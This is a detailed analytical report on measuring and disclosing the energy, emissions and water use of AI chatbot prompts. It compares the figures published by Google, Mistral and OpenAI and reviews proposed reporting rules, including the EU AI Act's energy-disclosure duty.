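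Financial records suggest that commercial developers follow a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it compares the estimated cost of training their released models with the spending disclosed in stock-market filings, and finds shares of 22.6% and 12.3%, respectively. These figures measure spending rather than energy, and the training costs rest on assumptions about chip prices and efficiency. At the Allen Institute, however, development's share of GPU energy (81%) was almost the same as its share of GPU time, so spending may be a fair guide to energy use.

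If final runs are 10% to 23% of the total, the 10,000 tonnes in Watershed's example would become roughly 44,000 to 104,000 tonnes. With lifetime use unchanged, training's share of the customer's location-based footprint would rise from 32% to between 68% and 83%. Mistral's summary does not say whether its 20,400 tonnes include experiments and failed runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* includes them in its figures for Moshi, a speech model from the private French laboratory Kyutai.

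Developers also have to decide how to divide the footprint of training among models. An experiment may improve several later models, and a large model may help train a smaller one by generating answers for it to imitate, a technique called distillation. Elsworth and colleagues write that Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes counting the energy used to generate those answers towards the small model, and the energy used to train the large model towards the large model only. Life-cycle assessments treat recycled aluminium similarly, counting the reprocessing but not the original smelting. Under this rule, a small model that answers most of a company's prompts might be assigned little of the training energy it depends on.

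### Making the chips and servers

Embodied emissions come from making hardware and buildings, and companies spread them over the equipment's working life. Google's figure of 0.010 grams per median prompt includes the embodied emissions of the accelerators and their host computers. Elsworth and colleagues don't mention buildings, cooling equipment, network switches or storage in this part of the calculation, which also excludes the chips that train Gemini.

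Apart from training, these omissions seem to have little effect on the carbon figures. Data-centre construction accounts for less than 1% of emissions in Mistral's breakdown. Watershed's paper estimates that host computers, racks, networks and buildings together add 25% to 40% to the emissions from making the accelerators. Google already counts the hosts, so adding everything else would raise its figure of 0.010 grams by at most 0.004 grams.

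Manufacturing emissions per prompt depend on how busy the machines are and how long they last. Google reported that its figure had fallen 36-fold in a year, to 0.010 grams, because each prompt needed less machine time. Watershed's paper uses Nvidia's figure of 164 kilograms for an H100 card and assumes the card lasts four years and processes 2.4 billion tokens a year. That gives 0.017 grams per thousand tokens, or about 0.009 grams for 500 tokens. The result is close to Google's, but it covers only the card, and 500 tokens is a guess at the combined length of Google's median prompt and answer.

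Other estimates of emissions from making the hardware are further apart. Morrison and colleagues assign 13 grams to each GPU-hour, or about 455 kilograms over four years of continuous use. Adding 40% to Nvidia's 164 kilograms for the surrounding equipment gives only 230 kilograms. Morrison and colleagues call their figure a rough approximation.

Mistral's assessment has the same weakness, because no reliable inventory for GPUs existed. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* called on Nvidia and other companies in the supply chain to release more data.

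ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has since closed part of the gap, using data from dismantled cards. A detailed analysis of Nvidia's A100 changed its estimated carbon footprint by less than 2%, but raised estimates of some other impacts, especially the use of metals and minerals, by up to 33%. Mistral's carbon figure is therefore more reliable than its antimony figure. Making, transporting and disposing of servers accounts for 11% of the carbon in Mistral's assessment but 61% of the materials.

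### Whether training belongs in a per-prompt figure

Sending one more prompt to a finished model causes no additional training, so a figure that leaves training out is more useful to a person deciding whether to ask Gemini a question. Including training would also let a company lower its per-prompt figure by increasing usage. If it persuaded its users to send twice as many prompts, the training share of each would halve, even though total emissions would rise.

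One argument for including training in per-prompt figures is that developers train models mostly because they expect people to use them. Watershed's paper compares a trained model to a factory, whose construction belongs in the footprint of the goods it makes unless the amount is negligible. By this reasoning, a figure that excludes training covers only the footprint of using a model that already exists.

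Google includes chip manufacture but excludes training. Both happen before the prompt, so timing alone can't justify the difference. A better reason is that a chip can process only so many prompts, so more traffic eventually requires more chips, whereas a single trained model can serve any amount of traffic. But high traffic also brings in the revenue and investment that pay for the next model, and no published data shows how much additional training follows from a given increase in prompts.

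Developers can publish training figures separately, as Mistral set out to do, and let readers decide whether to count them. Someone choosing whether to send a prompt can ignore training, and someone assessing a whole service can add it. Watershed's paper also recommends reporting training separately for now. Separate reporting works only if the developer states clearly what the training figure includes and how much the model has been used, and Mistral made neither clear.

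A company that trains new models continuously could instead divide each year's development energy by that year's prompts, without predicting how long any model will last. This would overstate a fast-growing company's energy per prompt, because it would assign current users' prompts all the energy used to develop models for a much larger number of future users.

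## Falling per-prompt figures and rising company totals

Google is the only one of the three developers to have measured a per-prompt figure at two dates. Elsworth and colleagues reported that between May 2024 and May 2025, the median Gemini text prompt's energy use fell 33-fold and its emissions fell 44-fold. Yet Google used over a third more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Both can be true because total use also depends on how many prompts people send and on everything else the company runs.

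### The 33-fold, 44-fold and 47-fold reductions

Google's white paper *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives starting values of 7.91 Wh and 1.43 gCO₂e for the median prompt in May 2024. These values and Google's carbon factors are enough to reconstruct all the reductions.

| Median Gemini text prompt | May 2024 | May 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
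| Energy | 7.91 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 33-fold |
| Market-based carbon factor | 135 g/kWh | 94 g/kWh | 1.4-fold |
| Scope 2 emissions | 1.07 g | 0.023 g | 47-fold |
| Scope 1 and 3 emissions | 0.36 g | 0.010 g | 36-fold |
| All emissions counted | 1.43 g | 0.033 g | 44-fold |

The Scope 2 value for May 2024 is 7.91 Wh multiplied by 135 grams per kWh, and the Scope 1 and 3 value is the rest of the 1.43-gram total. Some of the ratios are slightly off because of rounding.

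The 33 therefore refers to energy and the 47 to emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2). The 44 also includes hardware manufacture and the other Scope 1 and 3 emissions, which fell less. Dividing 1.43 grams by Google's rounded figure of 0.03 grams gives 48, which is easy to mistake for the Scope 2 reduction but is a rough estimate of the 44.

Google does not report how much water use per prompt fell. Its data centres used 1.15 litres of water per kWh in both years, so cooling water per prompt must also have fallen about 33-fold, from roughly 8 mL.

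Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better use of machines, which multiply to about 33. Lower emissions per unit of electricity, mostly the result of electricity contracts, contribute another factor of 1.4 and bring the Scope 2 reduction to a factor of 47.

### How much a change of models could explain

The factor of 23 combines different kinds of improvement. Some of the techniques in Google's paper, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, reduce the energy a given model uses. The paper also lists the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models. If these began answering prompts that a larger model used to answer, the median energy per prompt would fall even if no model had become more efficient. Google does not say how much of the factor of 23 came from such a change.

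A shift to small models could also account for part of the factor of 1.4 attributed to better use of machines. Elsworth and colleagues note that a smaller model can process more requests at once without making users wait longer. The fall in the carbon factor does not depend on the choice of model.

Google's way of calculating the median can exaggerate the effect of a change in the mix of models. Suppose a service had two models, one using 7.91 Wh per prompt and the other 0.24 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rose from 49% to 51%, the median would fall 33-fold, while the mean would fall by less than 4%. Gemini's mean probably fell by much more than 4%, given the technical changes Google describes, but Google has not published enough data to confirm this.

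Newer chips may account for some of the factor of 23. The paper lists custom hardware among the causes, but the factors of 23 and 1.4 together account for the whole energy reduction, leaving no separate factor for hardware. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) rates its Trillium chip as 67% more energy-efficient than the earlier TPU v5e. If Gemini had moved entirely from the v5e to Trillium, the hardware would explain a factor of 1.67 and leave about 14 for the models.

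Replacing a large model with a small one is a real saving if the answers are as good, and Vahdat and colleagues write that answer quality improved. But the reduction started from a high level. Gemini's median in May 2024 was 7.91 Wh, more than twice the 3 Wh that de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT and 26 times Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4o. A second 33-fold reduction would bring Gemini's median to 0.007 Wh.

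Google has not published a figure for May 2026. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a web page that also presents results for 2025, still gives the 33-fold and 44-fold reductions "over a 12 month period". Only a footnote gives the dates compared, May 2024 and May 2025, and it adds that the median prompt's energy use may change with new models and user behaviour.

### Google's totals for 2024 and 2025

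The table compares the 2025 totals with those Google first reported for 2024. Electricity is in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours, and emissions are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Measure | 2024, as first reported | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 32.1 | 43.6 | +36% |
| Operational emissions, market-based | 3.13 | 2.90 | −7% |
| Operational emissions, location-based | 11.36 | 15.23 | +34% |
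| Capital goods, including servers and buildings | 6.34 | 8.98 | +42% |
| Scopes 1, 2 (market-based) and 3 | 15.19 | 18.85 | +24% |

The electricity figures cover all of Google. The 2024 figure comes from TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*, and the 2025 figure comes from New Project Media. Data centres used more than 97% of the 2025 total. Brandt puts the increase at 37%, which suggests that Google has since revised its 2024 total down to about 31.8 TWh.

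Brandt also reports that operational emissions fell by 2%. This figure covers Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions, so it is reduced by Google's clean-energy purchases and excludes the supply chain. Under the location-based method, emissions from the same operations rose by about a third from 2024, nearly as much as electricity use.

The 2.90 million tonnes that Ernst & Young reviewed for 2025 are 7% below the total Google first reported for 2024, so a 2% fall implies that Google later lowered its 2024 total to about 2.96 million tonnes. The reason may be Alphabet's decision to count overhead electricity at some leased data centres under Scope 3, in a category that came to 555,000 tonnes in 2025. Adding the whole category back would raise operational emissions to 3.46 million tonnes, 10% more than Google first reported for 2024. That is an upper limit, because the category may include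 other emissions, but a 2% fall is small enough that a reclassification could turn it into a rise.

Emissions from manufacturing grew faster. Alphabet's emissions from capital goods rose by about 42% in 2025 as it bought more machines and built more data centres, even though Scope 1 and 3 emissions per prompt had fallen 36-fold.

Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total emissions rose by 18%, the largest increase the company has reported, mainly because of the manufacture of AI hardware. The 18% figure appears to use the narrower accounting behind Google's climate targets, which leaves out some supply-chain emissions. Google's water consumption rose by 34%.

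### The charge of efficiency-washing

In *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, the climate and energy writer Ketan Joshi (2026) accused Google of "efficiency-washing" in its 2026 environmental report, meaning that it played down the absolute impact of its decisions. The same objection applies to the 33-fold reduction. Joshi says Google's electricity use rose from 31 to 43 TWh, almost certainly because of generative AI. He argues that the grids supplying Google have to generate more power to meet this demand, some of it from coal and gas. He thinks Google should stop building AI infrastructure if it is doing so faster than those grids are becoming cleaner.

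One reply is that the totals cover much more than AI. Google's 2025 report attributed the previous year's growth partly to its cloud business, Search and YouTube, but gave no breakdown. These services overlap with AI, since Google rents AI computing to cloud customers and puts AI answers in Search. In 2026 Brandt linked the surge in electricity use more directly to demand for AI. Joshi's explanation is therefore plausible for much of the growth, although Google has not published the figures needed to test it.

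The totals also include training and the energy for images, video and other products, which the Gemini figure leaves out. A rough calculation suggests that these contribute far more to the totals than ordinary text prompts do. At 0.24 Wh each, Google would have to serve about 135 billion prompts a day, or roughly 17 for every person on Earth, to account for the 11.8 TWh increase in its data centres' energy use in 2025. Even if the mean prompt used 2.7 times as much energy as the median, as in the university model, Google would have to serve 50 billion a day.

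A billion Gemini text prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2% of Google's total electricity use. Google has not published the actual number of prompts. A share that small would support Google's position that its growing electricity use does not contradict the fall in Gemini's energy use per prompt, but it would also mean that this improvement affects little of the company's total.

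Another reply is that electricity use has grown because more people find the services useful. That is a reason to consider the benefits alongside the environmental harm, but it doesn't reduce the emissions. Joshi is concerned with Google's decision to build more data centres, and the company's totals are more relevant to that decision than a per-prompt figure.

Brandt states that more efficient hardware and software, together with clean-energy purchases, avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions at Google in 2025, and that the company's footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. If this comparison assumes the same amount of computing in both cases, it probably overstates the savings. Without the efficiency gains, AI would have cost more to run, and Google might have offered less of it.

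### The rebound effect

When a service needs less energy, it becomes cheaper to provide, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million prompts a day at 1 Wh each, and its developer halves the energy per prompt. If traffic stays the same, the service saves 500 kWh a day. If the lower cost raises traffic to 1.4 million prompts a day, the service uses 700 kWh and saves only 300 kWh. The extra prompts cancel 40% of the expected saving, which is a rebound of 40%. Above 2 million prompts a day, the service uses more electricity than before, which economists call backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

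Only extra use caused by the efficiency gain counts as rebound. According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, but many of the new users would have started using it anyway because the models improved or their friends used it.

Most chatbot users pay nothing per prompt, so they don't notice when a prompt becomes cheaper to answer. The developer does, and can spend the saving on larger models, longer reasoning or AI answers in more products. Much of the rebound could therefore be more computing per request. Electricity is also a small cost compared with hardware, so the larger incentive to improve efficiency is probably that each prompt needs fewer chips. Google's Scope 1 and 3 emissions per median prompt fell about 36-fold, and the machine time per prompt may have fallen by a similar factor.

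The evidence for a rebound in AI is suggestive but weak. Ostrovsky writes that larger models, and the demand they attract, have outweighed the savings from better software and hardware. That claim is consistent with backfire but does not show how much of the demand the savings caused. Google's own figures cannot show whether a rebound has occurred, because they combine many services and nobody knows how much electricity the company would have used without the efficiency gains.

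Forecasts often leave out the rebound. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* estimates that improvements close to adoption could cut energy per query 8- to 20-fold, but its totals for a large service are based on a billion queries a day both before and after the improvements. Estimating the rebound would require data on how usage responded to a fall in cost, which no major developer has published.

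### When the figure becomes a target

Elsworth and colleagues want the per-prompt figure to encourage efficiency. A broad measurement boundary helps, because an engineer who has to count idle machines has a reason to switch them off. But a company under pressure to report a lower figure could also find ways to do so that bring little or no benefit to the environment.

Sending easy prompts to a small model is the least objectionable way to lower the median, because each of those prompts uses less energy. The published median can still exaggerate the benefit, as in the earlier three-model example. Companies have good commercial reasons to use small models, and Google's paper gives no indication that the company chose them to lower the median.

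A company could also lower its per-prompt figure by increasing the number of prompts. If a chatbot gave a long answer in three parts, each in response to a separate prompt, the energy per prompt might fall from 0.60 to 0.22 Wh, but the whole exchange would use 0.66 Wh because the model has to process the earlier text again. Similarly, if a service handling 100 prompts at 0.24 Wh each added 100 trivial, automatic ones at 0.02 Wh each, its mean would fall to 0.13 Wh while its electricity use rose by 8%.

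Changing the definition of a prompt would have an even larger effect for agents. Hausfather's coding log averages about 150 Wh per typed prompt but 12 Wh per model call. Google counts user prompts, whereas the Microsoft study counts each input and output as a query, so an agent's task counts as several. Both definitions are legitimate, but a company that switched from the first to the second could report a twelvefold improvement without saving any energy. There is no sign that Google, OpenAI or Mistral has done this, though OpenAI and Mistral have not published a series of measurements that could show such a switch.

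Certificates affect only the carbon figure. If Google bought enough to bring its market-based factor to zero, emissions per median prompt would fall from 0.033 to 0.010 grams, although the machines would use just as much electricity and the purchases might not lead to any new clean power. According to Ernst & Young's report, Alphabet bought some hourly certificates on the open market in addition to those from its long-term agreements. The rules allow this, and Google signed its first clean-power agreement in 2010, long before it published any figures for Gemini, so the purchases are not evidence of manipulation.

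Air cooling saves water on site but uses more electricity, so it lowers the water figure and raises the energy figure. Suppose a data centre switched from water to air cooling and its PUE rose from 1.09 to 1.20. The reported water use of a median prompt would fall from 0.26 mL to zero, but its electricity use and location-based emissions would rise by 10%. Total water use, including water used by power plants at the American average rate, would fall by only 18%, from 1.01 to 0.83 mL. In Washington State, which has many dams, the total would hardly change.

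The switch can still be worthwhile in a dry place, and Google uses air cooling or other alternatives at sites with high water risk, including Mesa in Arizona and Canelones in Uruguay. Google Cloud says it will keep using water in some other regions to save energy. This raises the water figure Google publishes for Gemini, which a company concerned only with lowering that figure would avoid.

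## Proposed rules for reporting

No rule required OpenAI, Mistral or Google to publish per-prompt figures, and each decided what to count. Companies, standards bodies and regulators have since proposed common rules. Most of the proposals address one or two of the disputes over the 2025 figures, and few include independent checks.

### Google's boundary and Mistral's indicators

Elsworth and colleagues want other developers to count the same equipment that Google counted for its 0.24 Wh. If OpenAI did so, readers would know whether Altman's 0.34 Wh is already complete or should be nearer 0.7 Wh. The disputes over medians, clean-energy purchases and power-plant water would remain. Developers would also leave out what Google left out, such as internal networks and storage, and no outsider has verified Google's figure.

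Mistral AI proposes three indicators: the total impact of training a model, the impact of each answer, and the share of the model's life-cycle impact that comes from inference. It suggests making the first two mandatory and the third optional. It also recommends using location-based emissions and including hardware manufacture. Reporting the indicators this way would settle the carbon dispute and quantify the impact of training.

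The optional indicator is meant to show whether a developer has spread the impact of training over enough use. Combined with the other two, it would also reveal how much people use the model. If training and inference make up the whole life cycle, then:

- number of answers = (training impact ÷ impact per answer) × inference share ÷ (1 − inference share)

Given Mistral's figures of 20,400 tonnes and 1.14 grams per answer, an inference share of 50% would mean 18 billion answers, and a share of 80% would mean 72 billion. Mistral does not mention confidentiality, but few companies would want competitors to estimate their usage this way.

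None of the three indicators measures electricity use. Mistral's own disclosure also left it out, which Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* criticised. Buyers relying on these indicators therefore could not tell an efficient model from one that runs on a clean grid.

Mistral used AFNOR's Frugal AI method for its assessment. Arcep (2025), the French communications regulator, suggested to the European Commission that a common method could draw on the same framework, with a transparency requirement for the largest providers. So far this is only a suggestion, but it would turn a voluntary French method into a European requirement.

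### A framework for companies that buy AI

The most detailed proposal is Watershed's white paper for customers, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, which also lists the data customers should request from providers. John Bistline led the work. He and five other contributors are at Watershed, and the remaining two are at Stanford and Tsinghua universities. The paper lists no outside funder.

Watershed benefits if more companies measure their AI emissions. Its software clients include Walmart, according to Trellis' *New suggested way to estimate AI emissions*. In *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, Bistline writes that the team consulted two Watershed customers, Block and Okta, and a non-profit, the Business Council on Climate Change. Watershed presented the framework at an event with Cooper Elsworth, first author of Google's paper.

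The framework has three tiers, and a company uses the highest one for which it has data. The paper applies them to its hypothetical customer, with $100,000 of spending and 17.6 billion tokens a year:

| Tier | Data the customer needs | Estimated emissions (tonnes CO₂e) |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | Annual spending on AI | 13.4 |
| Activity, simplified | Total tokens | 9.1 |
| Activity, detailed | Input and output tokens, model, region | 5.4 location-based, 3.7 market-based |
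| Provider | The provider's own figures | 4.5 location-based, 3.2 market-based |

The Spend Tier multiplies each dollar by 0.134 kilograms, an average for data processing and hosting. It overestimates here because AI companies charge more for each unit of electricity than ordinary web hosts do. It could underestimate for a cheaper service or a dirtier grid.

The Provider Tier's lower result is weaker evidence for disclosure than it looks. The Provider Tier and the detailed Activity Tier both start from Google's 0.24 Wh and an assumed 500 tokens per prompt, which gives about 8,400 kWh for this customer. Only the Activity Tier then multiplies by a PUE of 1.45, an American average, and this accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. Google's figure already includes a PUE of 1.09, so the Activity Tier counts that overhead twice. The 500 tokens is also a guess, and at 250 the energy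 per token would double.

The framework lists 15 requested disclosures in three priority groups. The essential ones are the model family, the energy per 1,000 tokens, the location-based and market-based emissions per million tokens, and the region that served the request. The next group includes separate energy figures for input and output tokens, training emissions per million tokens, the share of electricity generated on site, power usage effectiveness (PUE), and the dates the data covers.

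A provider that supplied all of this would settle most disputes over carbon. Customers could multiply a rate per token by their own usage, so they would not need to know whether the figure for a typical prompt was a median or a mean. But many companies could not do this because their staff use chat applications that hide token counts.

Water figures would remain in dispute because the framework covers only on-site water use and makes reporting it optional. Outside assurance is optional too, so a customer might have no independent check on any of the numbers.

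### Rating models whose developers keep them secret

The AI Energy Score benchmark can compare closed models without disclosing their size or traffic. The developer runs the standard test privately and uploads the log files. It must sign an attestation, which Hugging Face says ensures that results are accurate and reproducible. Hugging Face then publishes only aggregate results.

This would show which of two models uses less energy for the same work, but not how much either uses in a busy commercial service, since the test runs one query at a time. The official ranking also accepts only results from Nvidia H100 chips, so Google would have to run Gemini on hardware that may have little in common with the TPUs that serve its users. Hugging Face does not describe repeating the test, so the main check on a result is the developer's signature.

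Buyers could give that signature more force. Hugging Face has drafted a contract clause that may put a supplier in breach if it withholds the required energy figures or if its model deviates materially from its score. A large customer could insist on such a clause without waiting for a law.

### International standards

By 2026 more than a dozen working groups said they were developing standards for AI emissions, but Bistline and his co-authors found none in wide use. In *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), Kim, Yoo and Chung also found measurements hard to compare because studies draw different boundaries and use different indicators. They point to a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), TR 20226:2025, which covers indicators for an AI system's whole life cycle, from computing load to disposal. ISO technical reports provide information but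 set no requirements.

The closest thing to a usable standard is Software Carbon Intensity for AI, which the Green Software Foundation built on the international standard ISO/IEC 21031:2024. It uses emission factors for the local grid, includes hardware manufacture and excludes carbon offsets. Using local factors for Google would give the higher, location-based carbon figure. But the specification is a guide to how customers organise their accounts and sets no disclosure rules for providers, so it cannot supply the missing energy data.

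### What the EU AI Act requires

Of the jurisdictions considered here, only the European Union imposes a legal duty aimed at the energy use of AI models. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers that do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used.

The Act does not specify whether this requirement covers inference. It appears in a list of information about a model's development, which suggests training. But the phrase "of the model" is not limited to training, and MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operations. The legal analysis *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) treats inference as a gap in the Act and proposes an interpretation that would close it. The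 training-only reading fits the text better. It also avoids a practical problem, since the developer of an open model cannot know how much electricity other people use to run it.

The official paperwork follows the narrower reading. A voluntary Code of Practice helps providers comply with the Act, and its *Model Documentation Form* has a field for training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, the only field is for the number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on specified hardware. Converting operations to energy requires knowing how heavily the chips are used, which was the least certain input in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o.

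The energy information that providers document under the EU's AI Act is not public. The AI Office and national authorities can obtain it only by requesting it for a stated purpose, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect what they receive. Even businesses that build products on the model have no right to the energy information. A provider could therefore comply fully without giving its users a per-prompt figure.

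### The dispute over missing data

The form lets a provider enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the figure because a computing or hardware supplier has withheld critical information. The provider must then state what kind of information it lacks. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act.

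Lagodinsky's argument is good because the Act already lets developers estimate unknown energy use from computing resources, and a developer that rents chips knows roughly how many it rented and for how long. The exemption would be most useful to companies that rely on other firms' data centres. Google runs most of its own, so it would have little justification for using the exemption.

The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole, not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that position. She closed the inquiry in October 2026. *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes the outcome as encouragement to the Commission, which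 is much weaker than an order to remove the exemption.

### What changed in 2026

The Commission gained stronger powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office plans to continue technical discussions with companies and to start formal enforcement only when these prove insufficient.

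Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the law's main changes as new deadlines, clearer responsibilities for supervisors and measures to improve legal certainty. The energy duty appears to stand, since this summary does not mention removing it.

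Providers still lack an official way to measure energy. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had given the estimation method a lower priority, according to an internal document. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that standards bodies have not yet delivered the energy standards the Commission requested.

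In April and May, as part of work on a possible successor, the Commission consulted developers and suppliers for a study on measuring AI's energy use and emissions. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study covers inference as well as training and could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. A label based on common tests would give the public information that confidential paperwork does not, but the Commission has not yet proposed one.

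### Rules for companies and buildings

Other European rules apply to whole companies. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to disclose Scope 3 emissions in every significant category, if climate change is material to their business. This gives large customers a reason to ask AI providers for data, though the directive does not require the providers to answer.

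Hugging Face argued in its comparison of disclosures that Mistral fell under the directive, citing more than 250 employees and revenue of €60 million to €100 million. Those figures would put Mistral below the present thresholds. Even a company that must report its total energy use does not have to give a per-prompt figure.

Data centres face separate requirements. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) described an April consultation on a European rating scheme. In September the EU proposed a sustainability label, ahead of minimum performance standards, according to *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water* (Holt, 2026). Such a label could help developers and researchers account for a particular building's overhead and water use when calculating per-prompt figures. It would not show how much of the building's electricity went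 to chatbots or how many prompts they answered.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Energy per token could help a competitor estimate a provider's costs. The framework's default for a large cloud company is 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, or 0.96 kWh per million. If a chip and its share of the server and building draw about 1.05 kilowatts, as in Epoch AI's calculation, a million tokens take roughly 0.9 hours of chip time, which costs about $1.80 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hypothetical customer pays $15, so the competitor would learn roughly how far the provider could cut its price.

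A competitor could infer less about the model's size from the same number, because energy use also depends heavily on batching and model design, as Caravaca and colleagues found. The competitor would also need to know the hardware and the batch size.

Under the framework, providers can also publish less sensitive figures. They can report a single rate for input and output tokens combined, and they can report training emissions as a ratio per million tokens, which conceals both the total emissions and the number of tokens served. These compromises make comparison less precise, but they address much of the objection.

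Bistline argues that secrecy also harms providers, because customers who lack their data make estimates that are too high. A common benchmark would put the hypothetical customer's emissions at 54 tonnes, at least ten times the framework's detailed location-based estimate. Customers are already turning to outside tools such as CLEER, whose first corporate user was the online marketplace Etsy, according to Trellis.

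This argument would persuade a provider whose true figure is lower than the estimates, but one with a higher figure gains from not publishing it. Much of the evidence that real services use less energy than estimated also comes from Google and from researchers at Microsoft, and both companies benefit from that conclusion. According to Trellis, in June 2026 Microsoft offered data similar to Google's, while OpenAI and Anthropic have not made such data a priority.

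Voluntary disclosure can penalise developers for counting thoroughly. Mistral counted more than Google did, and its much higher figures now appear beside Google's. This comparison would give other developers good reason to count less or publish nothing. A rule that made every developer count the same things would remove that disadvantage, which is a stronger argument for regulation than the hope that companies will see disclosure as good publicity.

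### Checking figures without publishing the data

An independent auditor could check a company's figure without disclosing confidential data. The auditor could inspect the electricity readings, records of which machines served a model and the number of prompts, then publish only whether the figure was correct. The auditor could also compare the figure with the company's total electricity use to make sure that no large group of machines was missing.

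Similar reviews already happen. Ernst & Young reviews Alphabet's annual emissions, and the assurance firm Apex verified the data in a dashboard that Amazon's cloud business launched in April 2026. The dashboard shows customers their emissions by service and region, but not per token. Extending such a review to a per-prompt figure would take more work, mainly to confirm how the company divides shared machines among its products, but it would not expose the underlying data to competitors.

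### What the three companies have published

The table compares the 2025 disclosures with the framework's list. Mistral's emissions figure comes closest to the framework's unit, because 1.14 grams per 400 tokens equals 2.85 kilograms per million output tokens, although this includes manufacture. Google would need to add only a token count to convert its 0.24 Wh figure. Under the framework, providers should also update their data within two quarters, so Google's May 2025 figure would have expired at the end of that year.

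| Requested item | OpenAI | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | No | Yes, Mistral Large 2 | No, only the Gemini Apps |
| Energy per 1,000 tokens | No, only per query | No | No, only per prompt |
| Separate energy for input and output tokens | No | No | No |
| Operational emissions per million tokens, by both carbon methods | No | Partly: location-based, per 400 tokens, with manufacture included | Partly: market-based, per prompt, with a location-based factor |
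| Region that served the request | No | No | No |
| Training emissions per million tokens | No | Partly: a total that probably includes some use | No |
| Share of electricity generated on site | No | No | Company-wide only |
| PUE | No | No | Yes, fleet average |
| Period the data covers | No | Partly: "as of January 2025" | Yes, May 2025 |
| Expiry date | No | No | No |
| Hardware manufacture per million tokens | No | Partly: included in the total per answer | Partly: combined with other emissions, per prompt |
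| Method used | No | Yes, AFNOR's Frugal AI | Yes, its own |
| Outside assurance | No | Partly: review by two consultancies | No |
| On-site water per kWh | No | No | Yes, fleet average |
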